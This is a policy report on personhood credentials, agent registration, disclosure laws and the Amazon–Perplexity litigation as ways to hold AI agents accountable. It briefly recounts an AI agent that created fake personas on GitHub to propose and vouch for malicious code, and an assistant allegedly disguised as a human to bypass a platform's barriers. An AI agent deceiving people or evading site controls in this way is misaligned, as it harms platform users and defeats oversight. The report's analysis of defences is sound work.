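Cryptography like that in Rescorla and Barnes's proposal can also be used to prove that someone is a person. If a site required this proof to open an account, its operator would know that a human had opened it, but not who was using it a year later. Governments could also require people and companies that run agents to register. Both measures are meant to make someone accountable for automated activity, and both are weakened when people lend, sell or steal proofs of identity.

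### How a personhood credential works

Researchers have studied anonymous credentials since the 1980s. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue for using them against deception by AI. Their design requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to use it to track that person from site to site, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

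The issuer of a personhood credential, which could be a government, a charity or a company, has to check that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. Identity documents are the simplest basis, but about 850 million people have no official ID. Iris or fingerprint scans would work for nearly everyone, although the issuer would have to handle sensitive data and trust the scanner. People already in the scheme could vouch for newcomers, but someone with two separate circles of friends might collect two credentials. Whatever the method, some of the evidence should come from an offline event, because AI can fake a selfie or a live video call. A passport meets this condition, since its holder once went through checks in person.

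Suppose a shopper with such a credential opens an account at an online shop:

1. When she enrols, her device creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. It can note that somebody has enrolled with her passport number without recording which key is hers.
2. When she opens the account, her device sends the shop a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the shop that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list, without revealing which one.
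3. Her device also sends a code, called a nullifier, which it computes from her credential and the shop's identity.
4. The shop compares the code with those it has already accepted. If the code is new, she gets an account.

A simple version of the code is

nullifier = H(private key, shop's name),

where H produces a hash. The same key at the same shop always gives the same code, so she can't open a second account unnoticed. At another shop the code is different, and the two shops can't match her accounts by comparing codes.

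Each issuer gives a person only one credential, and each site limits how many accounts that credential can open. If a site accepts m issuers and allows n accounts per credential, one person can open up to m × n accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, the limit is three accounts. A single issuer would allow a stricter limit, but Adler and colleagues reject that design because the issuer would gain too much power over who can take part online.

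The credential itself doesn't reveal who its holder is, but a site can still recognise her by her browser, and a dishonest site could trick her into uploading a passport to "renew" her proof. The 2024 design also assumes that AI can't break the best cryptography. Issuers should keep testing that assumption as AI gets better at mathematics, and should be able to replace an algorithm quickly.

Among early schemes, Worldcoin, which scans irises, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, while Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022. The government of British Columbia was also issuing a similar credential. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether existing schemes met both of their requirements. Membership figures don't show whether abuse declined on sites that accepted the credentials. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors had ties to OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded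 the company behind Worldcoin, though the paper endorses no particular scheme.

### When somebody else uses the credential

A credential that a site checks only at sign-up does little to keep an account under its owner's control. The owner can prove she is a person and then sell the account with its "verified human" label, which could make it better cover for an agent. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard for a site to detect when a verified user hands an account to an agent. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, so the site would again depend on behavioural detection.

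The shop could instead ask for proof of personhood again before each review, and check that the code matches the one from sign-up. A thief with only the owner's password or session token would then fail, because he lacks the owner's credential and his own would produce a different code. But someone who sold her account and kept her credential could approve each of the buyer's reviews, and a thief who had taken over the device holding the private key might pass too.

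A proof-of-personhood check protects against account theft much as a passkey does. Unlike a passkey, it can also stop one person from opening a thousand accounts.

Cancelling a stolen credential is harder than cancelling a bank card. If the issuer keeps no record of which credential belongs to whom, it protects its users' privacy but can't tell which one to cancel. It could give users a back-up code for cancelling a stolen credential, or make every credential expire quickly. If credentials lasted 30 days and thefts happened at random times, a thief who couldn't renew one could use it for 15 days on average, but honest users would have to renew about twelve times a year.

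Accounts that predate the scheme have no code on file. If the shop invites the users of these accounts to add one, a thief who controls a dormant account could add his own credential before the owner returns. The account would then carry valid proof of personhood, but for the thief instead of the owner. To prevent this, the shop would first need to establish who owns the account, with all the difficulties of account recovery. The thief's credentials would still limit how many accounts he could claim this way.

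Lending a credential to an agent can be legitimate. Adler and colleagues want people to be able to show that an agent acts for a real person without revealing who that person is. If the agent causes harm and its user does nothing about it, a site could suspend her right to send agents. The risk of suspension gives her a reason to supervise it. She should give the agent a limited permission rather than her private key, because with the key it could act as her on every site that accepts the credential. Proof that an agent acts for a real person still doesn't show whether that person owns the account the agent is using.

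### What a limit per person changes

The limit wouldn't stop the kettle maker from posting one false review with his own credential, but it would make posting a thousand from separate accounts harder. Today, a thousand sign-up codes at ten cents each cost $100. With three issuers and one account per credential, he could open three accounts himself and would need at least 333 other people to provide the remaining 997. If each charged a hypothetical $20, he would pay $6,660, and any of them might report him.

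Personhood credentials would also make bans more effective. Today, someone whose fabricated account is closed may return with a new one for another ten cents. With credentials, a platform could refuse every new account from a credential it had banned.

The $6,660 may be too high because people could rent out the same credential on many sites. Phone numbers already work this way. Anton Dek told the University of Cambridge that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers recover its cost on popular apps and profit from the rest. If a seller paid someone $20 and used their credential once on each of 500 sites, each account would cost four cents, less than a typical sign-up code. That price might not deter a buyer, though the number of accounts on any one site would still depend on how many people took part.

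Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people pass the personhood check and hand the accounts to AI. They expect farms to appear if a site lets one credential verify unlimited accounts. Even with a limit, farms could spread across many sites, and workers in poor countries might accept low pay. CAPTCHA-solving services already pay people a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

A limit also does little about schemes that need only one or a few believable accounts. In AISI's GitHub incident, the agent used one invented person to propose malicious code and another to vouch for it. If GitHub had required credentials, the agent would have needed a human's help to open either account, but one willing person with credentials from two issuers could have supplied both. A limit is most useful against abuse that depends on volume, such as floods of comments or ratings.

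### What registering an agent could mean

Agent registration could mean a public register of operators, an identifier that each agent carries, or records that AI companies keep about their customers. The table compares how each might work.

| Model | Who has to comply | What somebody checks | Downloaded model | Operator abroad | Stolen AI subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of operators | People and companies that run agents | Names, addresses and company documents | The duty applies, but evasion is hard to notice | Often beyond the authority's reach | Points to the AI company at best |
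| Identifier for each agent | Whoever runs the agent | That the identifier is genuine and leads to somebody | The operator can leave it off | Works if sites trust the foreign issuer | May lead to the innocent subscriber |
| Customer records | AI companies | Customers' identities or payment details | No AI company has a record of use | A foreign company may keep few records or refuse to share them | Names the subscriber, though login data may help to find the thief |

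A register of operators would be the easiest to set up, since governments already register companies. It would mainly give websites someone to contact. But if it listed only the company behind a popular agent, a shop would still need that company to help find out which of its customers sent the agent.

Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent product from its instances, the copies that run for particular users with their own tools and histories. Like Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, an identifier for each instance would let a site single out one abusive customer. Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person who controls it, so that investigators could trace scams. They describe the ability to link an agent to a legal identity as useful, but not necessarily something to require. They warn that people can strip identity data from content and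 potentially remove watermarks.

AI companies could verify their customers much as banks already must under "know your customer" rules. Their records could help trace an agent even if it had shown the website nothing. After a complaint, the website could send the time and details of the visit to the AI company, which could look for the matching session. This would work only if the website knew which company to ask and both had kept their records long enough.

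A law could require AI agents to carry identifiers, but it would be harder to enforce than a law on licence plates. A police officer can see that a car has no plate, whereas a website would have to rely on an imperfect detector to notice an agent without an identifier.

Adler and colleagues suggest that even a voluntary scheme could expose bad agents. Agents with trustworthy users would have a reason to disclose this, so agents that didn't would start to look suspicious. That works only if most honest agents take part, and most don't use signed identities today.

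Registration would work much better when an operator is careless rather than criminal. OpenAI ran the agents that spent two months on a German wiki, and AISI ran those that targeted GitHub users. Neither was trying to escape a police investigation. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, a reliable identifier and a staffed contact address might have let them reach OpenAI instead of guessing from usernames.

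### Disclosure laws and NIST's work

Laws on bots mostly require telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Adler and colleagues report that some jurisdictions had such rules by August 2024, while a US federal bill from 2023 had not become law. They note that these measures did not require anyone to disclose who was using the AI.

California's bot law, passed in 2018, bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Selling kettles with false reviews is close to what the law was written to prevent. But it defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are entirely or almost entirely not those of a person. A fabricated account fits this definition better than a person's old account with six years of genuine reviews and one by an agent, which may not qualify as a bot.

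The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act's original timetable, that duty applied from August 2026. It plainly covers a chatbot, but it is less clear that an agent posting a review for strangers to read is interacting with them directly. The duty also doesn't require the company to name the person who sent the agent.

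In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started a programme covering AI agents' identity, security and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how businesses could apply existing identity standards to agents.

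The draft covers much of what a bank or shop would need. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a particular user and limit what it may do. They also ask how to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and how to tie an agent's action to a human's approval. These records could help settle a dispute with a customer who denies having sent an agent.

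The project would start with agents inside businesses, where an employer can control both the agent and the systems it enters. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues say later work could cover public-facing or individual agents. The first stage therefore would not cover an unfamiliar agent that logs in to a shopper's account.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a talk on 10 November, reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses and describes the project as still planned. The project is meant to produce a practice guide, which would help organisations that want to identify agents but wouldn't require anyone to register one.

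### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that a district judge granted an injunction on 9 March 2026, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, a company was held liable for continuing to enter Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had let it into their accounts. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the judge in the Amazon case found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation.

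The appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August because it found that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about what to do next, while the customer's browser exchanges pages with Amazon. Rijo reports that the judges found this description consistent with both companies' accounts. The main federal hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authority, and the court treated the assistant as the customer's tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

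The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win these hacking claims against Perplexity, but it didn't rank the customer's permission against the platform's. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) stresses that the opinion is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways.

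Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its customers after the ruling. The judges read the law narrowly partly because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. A customer could still break her contract with Amazon by sending an agent, even if she committed no crime.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says Perplexity told the judges something its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on a description of which computers did what. The lawsuit is back in the district court, which has not issued a final judgment on whether Perplexity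 is liable.

Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Amazon told customers in a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse keeps those details in secure storage and can't see them. Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the service.

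Muse could also test how far the Perplexity ruling extends. Nearly all of Muse's requests in DataDome's sample came from data centres, whereas Comet sends them from the customer's computer. If a company's own machines contact Amazon, a court might decide that the company is the one accessing the site. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users, though nobody yet knows how much help they will allow.

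A thief still has no permission to use someone's account. If anything, the August reasoning makes the thief harder to excuse, because under it the person who directs the agent is the one who enters. Investigators would still have to identify the thief.

### What phone and real-name rules suggest

The closest evidence on whether registration makes abuse more expensive comes from rules that tie phone numbers to identity documents. The high prices of sign-up codes in Japan and Australia suggest that it does, but expensive SIM cards in those countries could also explain them. Comparing prices before and after a country introduced photo ID checks would better separate the two causes.

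Dek explains that businesses can buy thousands of virtual numbers cheaply, but these often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms have learned to block them. A number from an ordinary mobile company is much harder to distinguish from a real customer's. ID checks on physical SIM cards therefore target the more useful numbers, although sellers can still offer numbers from another country, as sellers in Russia did after it banned third-party registrations.

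Higher prices for new accounts could also push some abusers towards old ones. If each new account lasted one day, a $157 established account would cost as much as 1,570 days of new accounts at ten cents each, but only about 32 days at $4.93 each, the Japanese price for a code. A rule aimed at fabricated accounts might therefore make stolen and bought accounts more attractive, unless platforms also protected those better.

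In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them, a broader rule. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012, after finding no clear fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. In 2011 hackers had stolen data on about 35 million users of a web portal and a social network run by the same Korean company.

The Korean evidence is discouraging for anyone who expects a register to stop abuse by itself, but it isn't a direct test. The Korean rule targeted insults and other illegal speech by people, not agents in compromised accounts. Someone who writes an insult in anger may not think about being traced, whereas a business planning fake reviews probably would. But any national register of agents would share the problem of movement to foreign sites.

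### Should governments make registration compulsory?

One argument for compulsory registration is that a register could identify a person or company to sue when somebody loses money to an agent. A personhood credential alone can't do this because it hides its holder's name. A register could also help a site contact an operator who doesn't know what their agent is doing, which may be enough to get the agent stopped.

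Registration might also deter deliberate abuse if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Suppose fake reviews would earn the kettle maker $2,000 and the fine is $20,000. If he cares only about money, the fine deters him when his chance of paying it is above 10%. Customer records could raise that chance considerably if he uses a commercial agent in his own name, but they would hardly change it for someone abroad who runs a downloaded model and acts through a stolen account.

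The most serious objection to a universal register is its weak reach. Supporters can answer that company registers are useful even though criminals set up false companies, and that denying abusers commercial agents would at least slow them down and leave them with worse agents. That is a fair answer as long as officials and websites don't treat registration as a sign of innocence, because a thief using a stolen AI subscription would appear as a registered customer.

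Requiring credentials can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Refugees may be unable to get the right documents, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. Adler and colleagues would reduce this danger by having several issuers and keeping credentials optional for basic services. But abusers can also use any site that doesn't require a credential. Such a site could set lower limits for unverified accounts instead of refusing them, so that a newcomer could post one review a week but not fifty in an hour.

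A register of agents could also become a record of what people do online. It might show which journalist was collecting documents or which patient had sent an agent to look for treatment. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the names and release them only to authorised parties, which would help. But the intermediary would still be an attractive target for hackers, and a future government might change who counts as authorised, so the safest register would hold few names.

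A duty limited to companies that run agents for many customers looks more workable than universal registration. It could require them to publish a working contact address, keep short-lived records linking sessions to customers, and answer properly documented reports of abuse. These companies are easier to find than individual users and already hold much of the information. Requiring everyone who runs an agent on a home computer to register would add far more names, and the people most determined to hide would be the least likely to comply.
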